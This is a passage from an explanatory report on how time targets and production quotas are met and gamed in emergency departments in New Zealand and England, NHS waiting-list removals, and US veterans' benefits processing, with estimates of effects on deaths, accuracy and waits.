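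Tenbensel and colleagues explain the differences by motive, opportunity and means. Every hospital had the opportunity, because its own staff recorded arrivals and departures and nobody outside checked, but motives varied. Hospital 1's chief executive put intense pressure on emergency staff, who had few spare beds and resorted to using ward corridors and stopping the clock early. Hospital 4's senior managers designed the approach themselves as part of a hospital-wide plan. Hospital 3 was under less pressure, and some of its clinicians refused to take patients off the screen early. It was the only one of the four that plainly missed the target.

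Hospitals 3 and 4 gained more means of gaming the target when they opened larger emergency departments and short-stay space in early 2011, and gaming there rose afterwards. The researchers think that Hospital 4's very short stays made the target much easier to meet, but the effect seems to have been smaller than that by the end of 2012. If 2.2% of patients stayed longer than four hours, leaving the 24% with very short stays out of the count would have raised that share to 2.9%, and 97.1% would still have left on time.

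Patients did benefit from the target, mostly in its first 18 months, before gaming intensified. Tenbensel and colleagues suggest that a measure like this becomes less effective after two or three years and needs adapting, and that a ministry could watch for spikes and suspicious final digits in recorded times at little cost. Data from four hospitals, mostly large and urban, can't show how common the pattern was nationally. The spike is also only indirect evidence of gaming, since some of those patients will have left sooner because staff worked faster.

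### Estimating waits without the target

*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) studies how the English target affected patients, using a method from tax economics called "bunching". A before-and-after comparison was impossible because no systematic records of waits exist from before 2004. Hospitals with and without the target could not be compared either, because it covered all of them at once. In tax research, bunching measures how many more people than expected report incomes just below the point where a higher rate begins. The size of this excess shows how far the tax changed their behaviour.

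Here the pile is the patients who left just before four hours. Gruber and colleagues set out the method in a 2019 draft, using 24.7 million visits to 184 departments between April 2011 and March 2013:

1. They counted the patients who left in each ten-minute interval after arrival.
2. They set aside every stay between 180 and 400 minutes, where the target might have changed the time of departure.
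3. They fitted a smooth curve to the remaining stays and carried it across the gap, as an estimate of when people would have left without the target.
4. They chose the upper end of the gap, 400 minutes, so that the extra patients before four hours matched the patients missing after it.

Far more patients left just before four hours than the curve predicts, and fewer left afterwards. From this difference, Gruber and colleagues estimate that the target shortened affected patients' stays by an average of 21 minutes, or 8% (19 minutes in a 2018 draft). Most of these patients would have left within four hours anyway. The rest, who would otherwise have stayed past the limit, left 59 minutes sooner, which implies that they were roughly a third of those affected. Across all A&E patients, the average reduction was seven minutes.

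### Estimating the effect on deaths

Deaths are harder to estimate, because the target changes who leaves in the fourth hour. Patients with long stays tend to be sicker. When some of them leave earlier, the death rate among fourth-hour patients rises even if everyone's care is the same as before. Gruber and colleagues therefore work out the death rate that this mixing alone would produce:

expected death rate = ρ·d₁ + (1 − ρ)·d₂.

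Here ρ is the share of fourth-hour patients who would have left in that hour anyway, and d₁ is their death rate without the target. The target moved the other patients into the fourth hour, and d₂ is the death rate they would have had with their longer stay. The economists estimated d₁ and d₂ by fitting another smooth curve to death rates by length of stay.

Suppose that, without the target, 60% of the patients who left in the fourth hour would still have left then, with a 30-day death rate of 2.5%, and the other 40% would have stayed longer, with a rate of 3.5%. The expected rate without the target is 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 2.9%. If the recorded rate is 2.5%, the target has cut the death rate by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%. These inputs are invented, but the 14% matches the published fall in deaths within 30 days. Comparing the recorded rate only with the 2.5% for patients who would have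 left in that hour anyway would show no benefit.

By the same calculation, patients had about 5% more tests, such as X-rays and blood tests. Their chance of admission rose by 4.6 percentage points, or 12%, but the extra admissions involved little extra treatment, so hospitals probably made many of them to meet the target. Costs over 30 days rose by about 5%, or £95 per affected patient in the IFS summary. Much of the increase was government payments to hospitals for admissions, which may have cost the hospitals less to provide. The reduction in deaths shrank with time, to 3% of deaths within a year. Assuming the benefit lasted only that year, each extra year of life cost about $43,000.

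Gruber and colleagues then ask whether shorter stays or extra admissions saved lives. Across 36 diagnoses, the target shortened stays most for the most dangerous conditions, and deaths fell most for these, but their admissions did not rise more than others. When wards were full, the target led to fewer extra admissions but shortened stays by about as much as on quiet days, and deaths also fell by about as much. Death rates fell most among patients with sepsis, stroke and other vascular conditions, which need fast treatment, and cancer deaths did not fall. In VoxEU, the economists say that these comparisons are not causal, but the pattern is what one would expect if shorter stays, rather than extra admissions, reduced deaths.

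### How far to trust the estimate

The estimate compares hospitals in 2011-13 with how the same hospitals would have done with the same staff and computer systems but no four-hour incentive. It leaves out any benefit from staff and systems that hospitals added after the target came in, so it is not enough to judge whether the target was a good policy.

The estimate also depends on the curve. If hospitals had slowed down patients with short stays to speed up those near the limit, the data outside the gap would be distorted too. Gruber and colleagues checked whether a queue of patients nearing four hours delayed new arrivals. It delayed those likely to stay more than three hours but not those with shorter expected stays, which fits the method's assumption.

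The weakest point is the assumption that the patients whom staff hurried out were typical of everyone who would otherwise have stayed past four hours. A busy doctor might well pick the easier cases to finish in time. In the invented example, the whole benefit disappears if the moved patients would have had a death rate of 2.5% instead of 3.5%. The economists tested the assumption on characteristics that hospitals can't change. They found no sign of a problem with age or ambulance arrival. The moved patients did have slightly worse histories of illness, but that would make the estimate too cautious. However, age, sex, ambulance arrival and past illness together explained only 6% of the variation in deaths, so the records could easily miss a difference that a doctor at the bedside would see. The economists also checked for false records by looking for too many round numbers, and estimated that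 staff had miscoded under 1% of records. But this check could not have caught a plausible false time such as 3 hours 52 minutes.

Other evidence is mixed but mostly favourable. According to the PoliticsHome briefing, a study at a single UK hospital and several Australian studies associated better performance on time targets with fewer deaths. However, Bevan and Hood cite a 2004 study by Rowan and colleagues that found no relationship between hospitals' star ratings and the quality of their adult critical care. This tests the four-hour rule only loosely, since each rating combined about 50 measures.

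A later study of more than 5 million patients in England found that those who waited over five hours in A&E before admission were more likely to die within 30 days, according to Medical Xpress (2022). The researchers estimated one extra death for every 82 patients admitted after six to eight hours. Patients who wait that long may differ from others in ways the researchers could not fully allow for, so this finding is also an association.

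The 14% looks high beside that figure. If the whole 0.4-point fall in mortality was among patients whose stays the target shortened, about one in 100 of them survived because they left an hour sooner. The later study found about as much harm from a delay of several hours, and it covered only admitted patients, who are sicker. An hour may matter most for a stroke or sepsis that nobody has yet recognised, as Gruber and colleagues suggest, or staff may in fact have hurried the healthier patients. The target probably saved lives, but the number is much less certain. The estimates are about 15,000 from the IFS for 2012-13 and 17,800 in the 2019 draft.

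### When a threshold that staff game can still help

The English target distorted decisions but probably also reduced deaths. Both can happen when delay itself causes the harm, because a doctor who decides sooner only to avoid a breach still gets a stroke patient to a specialist sooner. Likewise, a deadline for benefits decisions would get Ruth her higher payment sooner, whatever the caseworker's motive, but a deadline that cut an AI agent's reply time from ten seconds to five would do very little for her.

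Actual time in the emergency department also has to fall, not just recorded time. In England, the evidence on deaths suggests that it did, and in New Zealand most of the benefit came before the records became less reliable. Patients who are treated faster must gain more than others lose. Extra admissions costing £95 a patient may meet this condition, but the harm to eye patients in Bristol shows how badly a target can fail it.

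Finally, staff must be able to meet the limit in most cases. A four-hour target gives them a reason to hurry a patient who has been there for three and a half hours, but not one who has been there for six. The estimates come from years when most hospitals were close to 95%, and the IFS's case for the target applies only when hospitals broadly meet it. In March 2026, 23% of patients were over the limit. Many of them were in the range where the later study found extra deaths, and the target no longer gave staff a reason to hurry them. An agency that sets a deadline for benefit decisions would therefore also need to track claims that have already missed it, for example by counting those still open after twice the time allowed.

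## The NHS 18-week target and removals from the waiting list

Patients in England have a right to start planned treatment, such as a hip replacement, within 18 weeks of referral. The NHS aims to keep at least 92% of the waits on its list within that limit. In March 2012 it reached 93.2%, and the median wait was 5.2 weeks. It has not reached 92% since 2016. The government has promised to restore the standard by 2029 and set an interim target of 65% for March 2026. The NHS reached 65.3% that month, with a median wait of 11.3 weeks.

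In the same month, about one in six of the cases that left the waiting list had no reported treatment or other recognised ending. Health researchers and NHS England, the body that runs the service, disagree about how much of the fall in the list came from these removals.

### Pathways, clock starts and clock stops

The waiting list counts pathways, so a patient waiting for both a cataract operation and a new knee appears on it twice. A pathway begins, and its waiting-time clock starts, when somebody, often a GP, refers a patient for non-emergency treatment led by a consultant (a senior hospital doctor). At the end of March 2026 the list held 7.1 million pathways for about 6.0 million people, according to NHS England's *NHS referral to treatment (RTT) waiting times data March 2026* (2026).

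The clock stops when the patient starts a first treatment, declines treatment or dies, when a clinician decides not to treat the condition, or when the patient or clinician chooses to monitor it for now. NHS England counts all of these as completed pathways. In the detailed records that hospitals sent it for 2025, patients starting treatment made up 50% of reported completions and decisions not to treat made up 29%, according to NHS England's *Derived unreported removals*. A decision not to treat may be right, but it adds as much to the total as an operation does. The list also excludes any further wait for a follow-up appointment after the clock stops, which is the kind of wait that harmed the eye patients in Bristol.

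The 18-week percentage is the share of pathways still open at the end of the month that have been open for 18 weeks or less, so it leaves out everyone who started treatment that month. It was 65.3% at the end of March, and The Independent's *Government hits key NHS target to cut waiting times for patients* (2026) incorrectly reported this as the share of patients who "began hospital treatment within 18 weeks of referral".

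Until 2015 the NHS also had standards for completed pathways: 90% within 18 weeks for patients admitted to hospital and 95% for the rest. These standards gave hospitals a reason not to treat someone who had already waited 30 weeks, because doing so lowered their score. The standard for open pathways avoids this problem, but a hospital's score on it rises when long waits leave the list, whether or not those patients were treated. A hospital with 1,000 open pathways, 650 of them within 18 weeks, scores 65%. If 50 of the longer waits leave the list, its score rises to 650/950, or 68.4%.

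### The waiting-list equation

Over any month, the size of the list follows from what joined it and what left it:

closing list = opening list + new referrals − completed pathways − unreported removals.

Hospitals report every term except the last, unreported removals. These are pathways that left the list without a hospital reporting them as completed, and NHS England calculates their number as whatever makes the two sides balance. The table combines NHS England's March figures, the figures in its *NHS referral to treatment (RTT) waiting times data February 2026* (2026), and the unreported removals that the Press Association calculated for both months.

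| | February 2026 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New referrals (clock starts) | 1,747,178 | 1,953,170 |
| Completed with admission to hospital | 293,713 | 323,687 |
| Completed in other ways | 1,222,919 | 1,387,720 |
| Unreported removals | 261,553 | 351,835 |
| Change in the list | −31,007 | −110,072 |

In March, hospitals reported completing 1,711,407 pathways, 241,763 fewer than the number that joined. On those figures alone the list should have grown by 241,763. Instead it shrank by 110,072, from 7.22 million to 7.11 million, so 351,835 pathways must have left without a report. As a share of everything that left, that is

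351,835 / (1,711,407 + 351,835) = 17.1%.

The February sum differs by one from the fall of 31,006 published in Healthcare Management's *Target could be 'narrowly missed' despite waiting times progress*. The match is not an independent check, because the last term is defined as whatever balances the equation. That term is also a net figure, so if 400,000 pathways left unreported and 50,000 joined without a reported clock start, it would be 350,000. Hospitals can also revise their completions every six months, which reclassifies some unreported removals as completed pathways.

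The health minister Karin Smyth said in a written answer to Parliament, *NHS: Waiting Lists* (2026), that 21.8 million pathways left the list in 2025-26. Hospitals reported 18.6 million of them as completed, and the other 3.18 million, or 14.6%, were unreported removals.

### What an unreported removal can be

Most of the causes in the next table come from NHS England's explainer. *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down* (Watson and Fisher, 2025) adds paying for private treatment and leaving the country. The radio station LBC reports that removals also include people who did not answer a text message.

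| What happened | Why no completed pathway appears | Does the patient still need NHS care? |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital treated the patient but recorded it late | Hospitals have until the 13th working day of the next month, and cannot add earlier months' completions to a later month's figure | Not for this first treatment |
| Two entries existed for one referral | Staff delete the duplicate | Yes, under the other entry |
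| The patient missed the first appointment | The rules cancel the clock | Often |
| The hospital does not offer the treatment | The rules cancel the clock | Yes, somewhere else |
| The patient moved to another hospital | The clock keeps running there, so nationally the two changes cancel out | Yes |
| The patient had private treatment or left the country | Staff find out when they check the list | Probably not |
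| The patient died | Staff learn of it after the reporting deadline | No |
| The patient did not reply to a message | Staff assume the patient no longer wants treatment | Nobody knows |

Deaths account for a small part of the total. Smyth's answer counts 77,874 removals in 2025 where the patient died before treatment, including those that hospitals reported as completed. Many of these deaths will have been unrelated to the condition on the referral.

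The national booking system may also drop some patients. Referrals that have no appointment yet can sit on a worklist, and the system deletes them after 180 days without action. Watson and Fisher could not tell whether these become unreported removals or never reach the official list, in which case they form a second, uncounted waiting list. In *Electronic referrals for ongoing care* (2026), England's patient safety investigators at HSSIB have since examined the risk to patients who "disappear" from these worklists.

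NHS England argues that unreported removals closely resemble the completions that hospitals do report. For 113,000 of those in 2025 it had a reason on record:

| Reason | Unreported removals | Reported completions |
|---|---|---|
| Patient started treatment | 49% | 50% |
| Decision not to treat | 23% | 29% |
| Patient missed the first appointment | 11% | 1% |

The similarity is somewhat reassuring, but 113,000 is under 4% of a year's unreported removals. These are also the cases with a recorded reason, and the rest may well be less clear-cut.

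In a second comparison, covering far more cases, NHS England linked unreported removals to hospital records and found an outpatient visit or an admission for at least 73% of them, against at least 87% of reported completions. Both figures are minimums because the link leaves out scans and cannot match every visit. At most 27% of unreported removals, or about 860,000 pathways a year, therefore involved no hospital visit, and some of those were duplicates. However, a hospital visit does not prove that a patient was treated, since the 73% can include patients who have seen a consultant once and are still waiting for surgery.

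### Paying hospitals to check the list

Validation means checking whether each pathway belongs on the list. Watson and Fisher describe three kinds: technical checks for duplicates and errors, administrative checks such as asking patients whether they still want treatment, and clinical reviews of whether they still need it. Removing people who have already had their operation helps hospitals see who is still waiting and avoid wasting appointments.

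Validation and unreported removals overlap, but commentators often treat them as the same thing. Staff report a finished pathway as completed if they discover it in time for the monthly deadline; otherwise it becomes an unreported removal. A missed first appointment can produce an unreported removal without any validation.

In 2025-26 the NHS paid hospitals £33 for this work for each additional clock stop above an agreed baseline, and the total for the year was £32.535 million. The terms come from ministers' answers collected in *Repeated parliamentary attempts to obtain information on NHS waiting-list validation and removals* (2026), an annex to an MP's letter that the Office for Statistics Regulation published in July 2026. Hospitals received nothing for clock stops below the baseline, so press reports of £33 for every patient removed are not quite right.

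If all the money went out at that rate, it paid for about 986,000 additional clock stops. The health department says it does not hold a central figure for pathways removed through validation, so there is no official count to compare with this number. The department did estimate that a validation "sprint" from April to June 2025 led to around 250,000 more removals than in the same period a year earlier, but it did not estimate the return on the money.

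Hospitals receive the same £33 for deleting a duplicate as for removing a patient who still needs surgery but missed a text message. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, stopping the clock is the measured task, and finding out whether the patient still needs care is the unmeasured one. In January 2025, before the payments began, the trade journal HSJ reported concerns that the scheme could be "wide open to gaming". Under national guidance, a clinician has to agree before a hospital sends a patient back to their GP, and both patient and GP should get a letter. But the government has published no figures on how often hospitals follow the guidance or how many patients they remove by mistake, so the official statistics don't show whether wrongful removals are rare or common.

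### How much of the fall came from treatment

Watson and Fisher wrote for QualityWatch, a joint project of the Health Foundation and the Nuffield Trust, two health think tanks. They pointed out that in May 2025 hospitals completed only 86 pathways for every 100 new referrals. At that rate the list should have grown, yet it had been flat or falling since September 2023. They attributed the difference to unreported removals, which averaged 244,578 a month over the two years to March 2025. They concluded that a shorter list did not necessarily mean the NHS was meeting more need.

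NHS England attributes the fall to treatment. It told HSJ that 2,300 more patients a day were getting treatment than a year before, and that validation had "a small impact". According to its explainer, unreported removals have made up 14% of all removals since 2021, down from 17% before the pandemic. When the NHS met the interim target, NHS England's *"Huge moment" as the health service hits 18-week target* credited a record year in which 506,000 more people started treatment or completed their care than the year before.

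Past figures partly support NHS England. Before the pandemic, unreported removals averaged 281,000 a month, more than now, and the list was still growing, so their existence can't explain why it has since started to shrink. But the record number of completions doesn't explain it well either, because referrals rose too. In the year to March 2026, completed pathways per working day rose by 3.2% and new referrals by 3.0%. Completions involving hospital admission fell by 0.8%, so all the growth was in the other category, which includes outpatient treatment and decisions not to treat.

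The extra completions roughly kept pace with the extra referrals, while unreported removals rose to about 265,000 a month. Over the year, that was about 245,000 more removals than at the average rate of the previous two years, equivalent to most of the 312,000 fall in the list. This rough estimate overstates the effect of record-keeping if many of the extra removals were patients whose treatment the hospital had recorded late.

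Other estimates are lower. Sky News' *Nearly one fifth of improvement to hospital waiting list under Labour* attributes that share of the improvement in the 18 months after the July 2024 election to removals. Gooroo's *18-weeks recovery stalls as admissions fall* found that removals were not particularly high in November 2025, when the list dropped by 87,000, so validation probably wasn't the cause that month.

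In March 2026, completed pathways per working day were 2.6% higher than in February, while unreported removals per working day were 22% higher. The list fell by about 110,000 that month. It would have fallen by about 10,000 if unreported removals had matched the previous year's average, or by about 46,000 if they had continued at February's daily rate. HSJ's *Elective target hit after spike in ‘unreported removals’* quotes experts who said that the spike drove the "majority of the improvement" in March. Both estimates support that claim for the size of the list.

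The spike probably mattered less for the 18-week percentage, which rose by 2.7 points in March. If all of the roughly 100,000 removals above the yearly average were waits of more than 18 weeks, the figure would have been about 64.4% had they stayed on the list. They therefore account for at most 0.9 points of the rise, though in that case the NHS would have missed the target without them. If only half were long waits, the figure would have been 65.1% and the NHS would still have met the target.

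Hospitals were also doing more work. The government put in £120 million of short-term funding in the final months before the deadline, and the Health Foundation's analysis describes extra evening and weekend clinics. According to Nuffield Trust's *Welcome news for Streeting as NHS target hit* (2026), 70% of the progress since April 2025 came in the last two months. An HSJ analysis reproduced by the charity Patient Safety Learning found that 21 hospital trusts made their whole year's improvement in March. A&E departments similarly drafted in extra staff while the government was measuring them.

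In April the list grew again to 7.22 million, and the Nuffield Trust doubted that the NHS could keep improving through sporadic extra cash (*Waiting list progress stalls after NHS ‘sprint’*, 2026). By September it had reached 7.38 million, according to the doctors' union, the BMA (*NHS backlog data analysis*, 2026). That undid most of the previous year's fall, although about 66% of pathways were still within 18 weeks. If recent trends continue, the Health Foundation expects 92% of patients to be treated within 35 weeks by 2029, about twice as long as the government promised (Kirby, *NHS likely to fall ‘a long way short’ of waiting times target*, 2026).

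### What the published figures leave out

The Office for Statistics Regulation examined these figures in *NHS England’s Referral to Treatment RTT* (2026), published in March, days before the target fell due. It concluded that the statistics still met its code of practice, but that the public had too little information to judge the scale of unreported removals or interpret them. It asked NHS England to publish more information by April, to analyse why pathways close, and to set out how it would reduce unreported removals. NHS England responded with the explainer and began publishing the monthly number of unreported removals.

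Stuart Andrew, a Conservative MP, wrote to the Office for Statistics Regulation in June to ask whether the waiting list statistics were enough. It replied that they only partly met the need. The statistics do not clearly separate patients who had treatment from those removed without it, and they do not identify people who later go back on a list.

The annex to Andrew's letter lists 26 attempts by MPs of three parties to get such information between September 2025 and June 2026. By its count, four got an answer to the question asked, 14 got a partial or generic answer, and eight got no substantive answer. An opposition politician submitted the annex, but its list of gaps is consistent with the regulator's and goes further. The information still unpublished is the number of pathways removed through validation, the reason for each unreported removal, whether the patient knew, what happened to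 them next, and how many went back on a list.

Ministers have sometimes explained removals with more confidence than the data allow. On 9 June 2026 one told the Commons that more than 85% of removals resulted from patient care and roughly 15% from validation. The 85% are completed pathways, which include patients who declined treatment or died. On the 15%, Smyth said in a written answer six days later that validation is not the same as unreported removals.

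In *Referral to Treatment (RTT) Waiting Times Statistics*, a page on its plans, NHS England promised a "deep dive" during the summer and autumn of 2026 into the reasons for unreported removals. It does not appear to have published any results by early December.

A man who has waited 50 weeks for a knee operation might miss a text asking whether he still wants it and be taken off the list. His removal improves the 18-week figure as much as the operation would have. If his GP refers him again and the hospital does not restore his old clock, his recorded wait restarts at zero. Caroline Johnson, another Conservative MP, asked the health secretary in November 2025 how the figures would show the wait of a patient who had been through repeated validation, and did not get a clear answer.

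To tell this man from a patient who had the operation, the NHS would need to record why the hospital closed his pathway and check some months later whether he had been treated or was still in pain. A benefits office needs the same two pieces of information before it can count Ruth's claim as resolved, whether a caseworker or an AI agent closed it.

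## Production quotas in benefits processing

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays veterans monthly compensation for injuries and illnesses connected to their service. It completed a record 3 million claims in the year to September 2025, and it judges its offices and staff partly by how many they complete. Close audits of several parts of this work provide unusually good evidence on how a quota affects decisions.

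### How a claim moves through the VA

A veteran can claim several medical conditions at once. The VA rates each condition it accepts from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and then sets a rating for the whole claim that determines the payment. At the end of 2013 the basic payment ran from about $131 a month at 10% to $3,134 for a veteran rated at 100% with a spouse and one child, according to GAO's *Veterans' Disability Benefits* (2014), from the audit office that works for Congress. A claim goes through four steps:

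1. Development: a claims processor gathers the service records, medical records and examinations.
2. Rating: a specialist decides whether each condition is connected to the veteran's service and how severe it is.
3. Award: a processor looks over the decision and prepares the payment and the letter.
4. Authorisation: a senior processor checks that the right person signed the application, that the decision covers every condition claimed and that the dates are correct, and then releases the payment and the letter.

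The VA tracks benefits processing in units called end products. Each regional office has a yearly goal for completed claims, which is part of its director's performance standards and sometimes affects bonuses. In the year to September 2024, the Philadelphia office needed about 62,000 completions for its director to rate as "fully successful" on this measure, 64,400 for the next grade and 66,900 for "outstanding". Individual staff have production targets too. They must also spend 80% of their working hours in the year on cases, and can lose their jobs if they miss either target, according to *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes*, an article by the Washington news outlet NOTUS.

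The VA's backlog is the number of claims open for more than 125 days. A claim leaves the backlog when the VA decides it, whether the decision is right or wrong.

### One official in Philadelphia

In July 2024, somebody told the VA's inspector general that a senior processor in Philadelphia was "blindly" approving hundreds of decisions a day. The resulting review, VA OIG's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025), confirmed the allegation. The official authorised about 85,300 claims in three years, 19 times the average for the job, and spent 4.7 minutes on each, compared with about 21 minutes nationally.

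| Year to September | Claims the official authorised | Average for other senior processors | Official's minutes per claim | Official's share of the office's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17,448 | 1,222 | 6.3 | 37% |
| 2023 | 39,638 | 1,509 | 3.6 | 56% |
| 2024 | 28,225 | 1,801 | 4.2 | 36% |

Speed accounts for only part of the 19-fold difference. By the VA's timings, the official worked about four and a half times as fast as colleagues elsewhere and spent about four times as many hours on authorisation, which took other senior processors an average of about 530 hours a year. At the national pace, the 85,300 claims would have taken 30,000 hours, or nearly five people working full-time for three years. An assistant manager wrote in October 2023 that it would take four people to replace the official.

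The office depended heavily on the official's work. In 2024 it completed 67,151 claims that counted towards its goal, about 250 more than the "outstanding" level. Without the official's 22,530 claims, it would have completed 44,621, or 72% of the lowest goal, although colleagues would no doubt have processed some of those claims.

To find out whether the official was checking anything, the auditors looked at which documents the official opened in the first half of 2024. Across about 15,600 decisions, the official opened 28 claim applications, six military discharge records and four forms appointing a representative. Nearly every other document opened was the written decision itself, which can't show whether it covers everything the veteran claimed. For about 300 decisions, the official opened nothing.

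The auditors then drew a random sample of 32 decisions and found at least one error in 27, or 84%. With so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 93%. Over half the decisions had procedural faults, such as a wrong label in the computer system, that did not directly affect benefits. Other errors were more serious. One veteran's claim included sleep apnoea, but nobody ever decided that part. Another veteran received about $14,300 too much on an application signed by a lawyer who no longer represented them. The auditors estimated that underpayments and overpayments totalled at least $2.2 million over the six months.

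The review sampled only this official's work, so it doesn't show how far above normal 84% is. Many of the mistakes began with the staff who prepared the decisions, and the official's job was to catch them.

Managers had long known how many claims the official was authorising. When the district office first asked questions in 2023, the official's supervisor and an assistant manager told each other they had expected this for years. The district director wrote that it was "not physically possible" to authorise so many claims and do the job properly. The head of the Philadelphia office replied that the official mostly handled simple claims that a supervisor had already screened. But only 55% of the claims had three or fewer conditions, and the supervisor told the auditors that not every claim was screened.

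The office then limited the official to eight to ten authorisations an hour, which still left only six to eight minutes for each, and the official sometimes exceeded the limit. By March 2024 the head of the office called the rate "mathematically and systematically impossible", but the manager in charge answered that necessity outweighed the risk. National officials analysed the case twice that year without checking which documents the official had opened, and they recommended no changes. Goodhart's second reason for distrusting targets applies here, because the managers who could have stopped the practice had goals that depended on it.

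### Why the quality reviews did not catch it

The official's quality rating for 2023 and 2024 was 96.9%. VA reviewers generally check three randomly chosen cases a month for each senior processor, which came to less than 1% of this official's work. Both the VA's analysts and the auditors thought this sample was too small to judge the quality of that work.

The small share can't be the whole explanation. Three cases a month comes to about 72 over two years. If 84% of the official's decisions had faults that the reviewers would have counted, they should have found about 60 faulty cases, and a score near 97% would have been practically impossible. The reviewers must have applied an easier test than the auditors or scored it differently.

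The VA's reviewers use a checklist of tasks, so a decision with one fault may lose only a few marks. A director in the inspector general's office told NOTUS that this checklist is limited, while her auditors look for any departure from policy or law and therefore find a higher error rate. The reviewers also worked for regional offices that each had their own completion goal. An agency needs to define what counts as an error before it decides how many cases to check.

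### The 2026 backlog drive

The VA's backlog passed 400,000 claims in 2024, after a 2022 law made millions more veterans eligible for benefits. By 2026 it had fallen to around 70,000. The average time to process a claim fell from 141.5 days in January 2025 to 80.7 days in spring 2026, according to MeriTalk, a site covering government technology. American Legion's *VA processes 2 million disability benefits claims in record time* (2026) reports that the VA had decided 2 million claims in the 2026 financial year by 1 June, earlier than in any previous year.

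The current administration is responsible for only part of this decline. Under the previous administration, the VA hired thousands of claims processors, and pending claims had already fallen by nearly half from their peak by the time it left office. Mark Takano, a Democratic congressman, pointed out that in 2022 the VA had forecast both the rise and the fall. Since 2025 the VA has relied on compulsory overtime, automated tools for gathering evidence and pressure on staff. It offered benefits staff a day off and ten days of home working if they cut the backlog to 64,000. They got it below 70,000 but missed the target and did not get the reward.

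Over the same period, the VA's denial rate rose from 35% of claims in the year to September 2024 to 38% the next year and 39% in the last three months of 2025, according to internal figures that NOTUS obtained. In those three months the VA completed nearly 30,000 more claims than in the same months of 2023, but granted 9,000 fewer. The higher rate does not prove that more claims were wrongly denied, since the mix of claims may have changed. But some individual cases are hard to defend. Paul Rushing, an Army veteran who had a stroke at 54, sent in new medical evidence after a refusal. The VA refused him again within days, and according to documents NOTUS reviewed, the person who decided the claim had not assessed the new evidence.

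The number of pending "higher-level reviews", in which veterans ask the VA to look again at a decision, has doubled since January 2025. Margarita Devlin, a senior VA benefits official, told Congress that appeals had risen only because the VA was making more decisions, and that the appeal rate was steady at around 11%, according to The War Horse, a news site covering the military. Pending reviews could double even at a steady appeal rate, because their number also depends on how quickly the VA finishes them, and staff working overtime on first decisions may have less time for reviews. The appeal rate may also rise later, because veterans have a year to ask for a review and many recent decisions are still within that period.

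VA employees told NOTUS that when a veteran appeals a denial, the VA restarts its count of how long the claim has been pending. Suppose the VA wrongly denies a claim after 80 days, the veteran asks for a review 20 days later, and the VA grants the claim 110 days after that. The veteran has waited 210 days, but the VA can record two cases of 80 and 110 days, an average of 95, and neither enters the backlog of claims pending for more than 125 days. If the VA had taken 150 days and granted the claim the first time, the veteran would have been paid 60 days sooner, but the claim would have spent 25 days in the backlog.

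The VA has also raised quotas for lawyers at the board that hears appeals. Its most experienced lawyers now draft an average of four decisions a week instead of three. In a union-commissioned survey, about 97% of the lawyers said the new quotas made errors more likely, and 93% said they no longer had time for a completely fresh review. The union opposes the quotas, so these percentages are weak evidence of actual errors. One lawyer said that colleagues now send a case back as soon as they find one mistake and leave any others for someone else to find. The veteran may then have to appeal again.

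The VA replies that its accuracy has risen, and its published figures show that the share of claims without an error has gone from about 79% at the low point in 2024 to about 83%. The drive may still have caused mistakes. Accuracy fell while thousands of new staff were learning the job, and it would probably have recovered as they gained experience. Without the pressure, it might have recovered further. In spring 2022, before the hiring, accuracy on individual conditions was around 97%. It is now about 94%, and the target is 98%.

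### How 94% and 83% can both be right

At a congressional hearing in spring 2026, Devlin put the VA's accuracy at over 94%, the highest in two years. Tim Kennedy, a Democratic congressman, replied that the VA's own figure for whole claims was 83.31%, according to Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026). Both figures are correct but have different denominators. The 94% is the share of individual conditions that the VA decided correctly, a measure Devlin describes as "issue-based" in GovCIO Media & Research's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*. The 83% is the share of claims with no counted error. According to GAO, if a veteran claims five conditions and the VA gets one wrong, the claim scores 80% on the first measure and usually zero on the second.

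If every condition has the same chance p of a correct decision, and errors fall independently, the chance that a claim with n conditions is entirely right is pⁿ. With p = 94%:

| Conditions in the claim | Chance that every decision is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94% |
| 3 | 83% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 54% |

At 94% accuracy per condition, a claim with three conditions would be error-free 83% of the time (0.94³ = 0.83). This matches the published figure for whole claims, but partly by luck, because the average claim in 2013 had 4.9 conditions, for which the formula gives about 74%. The real figure is probably higher than 74% because errors cluster, so that one badly handled claim contains several of them. The two measures also count errors differently. Rating a condition at 10% instead of 20% always counts as an error in the per-condition measure, but counts in the whole-claim measure only if it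 changes what the veteran receives now. Counting the errors that the whole-claim measure leaves out would have lowered its 2013 figure by about two percentage points.

Sandra Flint, a VA official, defended the 94% figure, which scores individual decisions, because it shows which decisions go wrong. She said the 83% figure, which scores whole claims, "masks" the real problems because one mistake makes the whole claim wrong. Her argument holds for training staff, but the whole claim determines a veteran's payment, so the 83% is much closer to a measure of correct resolution. If that rate applied to all 3 million claims the VA completed in 2025, about half a million would have contained an error affecting benefits. MeriTalk's report of the hearing calls the 94% "claims-processing accuracy" without giving a unit, and many readers would take it to mean that six claims in 100 go wrong, when the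 figure is about 17.

The VA's own staff produce both figures, so neither is an independent check. VA OIG's *The STAR Program Has Not Adequately Identified and Corrected Claims-Processing Deficiencies* (2020) found that nobody could be sure the staff who did the national quality reviews were expert and accurate. The OIG has since found that the VA reviewed automated claims less rigorously than traditional ones.

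### Errors when the VA reduces a benefit

The VA can also make mistakes when it cuts a benefit it already pays. It must first write to the veteran with the correct reason and allow 60 days for a reply. VA OIG's *Review of VBA’s Processing of Adverse Actions for Service-Connected Disability Compensation* (2026), published in August, estimated that staff made errors in about 9,300 (34%) of 27,100 such cases closed in 2024. In about 4,000 cases, they did not give the veteran proper notice. The errors led to at least $16.9 million in overpayments and underpayments.

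One veteran's letter said that a heart condition had improved, but the VA made the cut because it thought its earlier decision was a mistake. The VA had no right to make the cut until it had sent a correct letter, so the auditors counted about $26,600 in underpayments over two years. In another case, staff proposed reducing a lung cancer patient's rating, but a colleague cancelled the end product before anyone made a final decision. The patient kept receiving the old amount and was overpaid by about $43,000 over 16 months.

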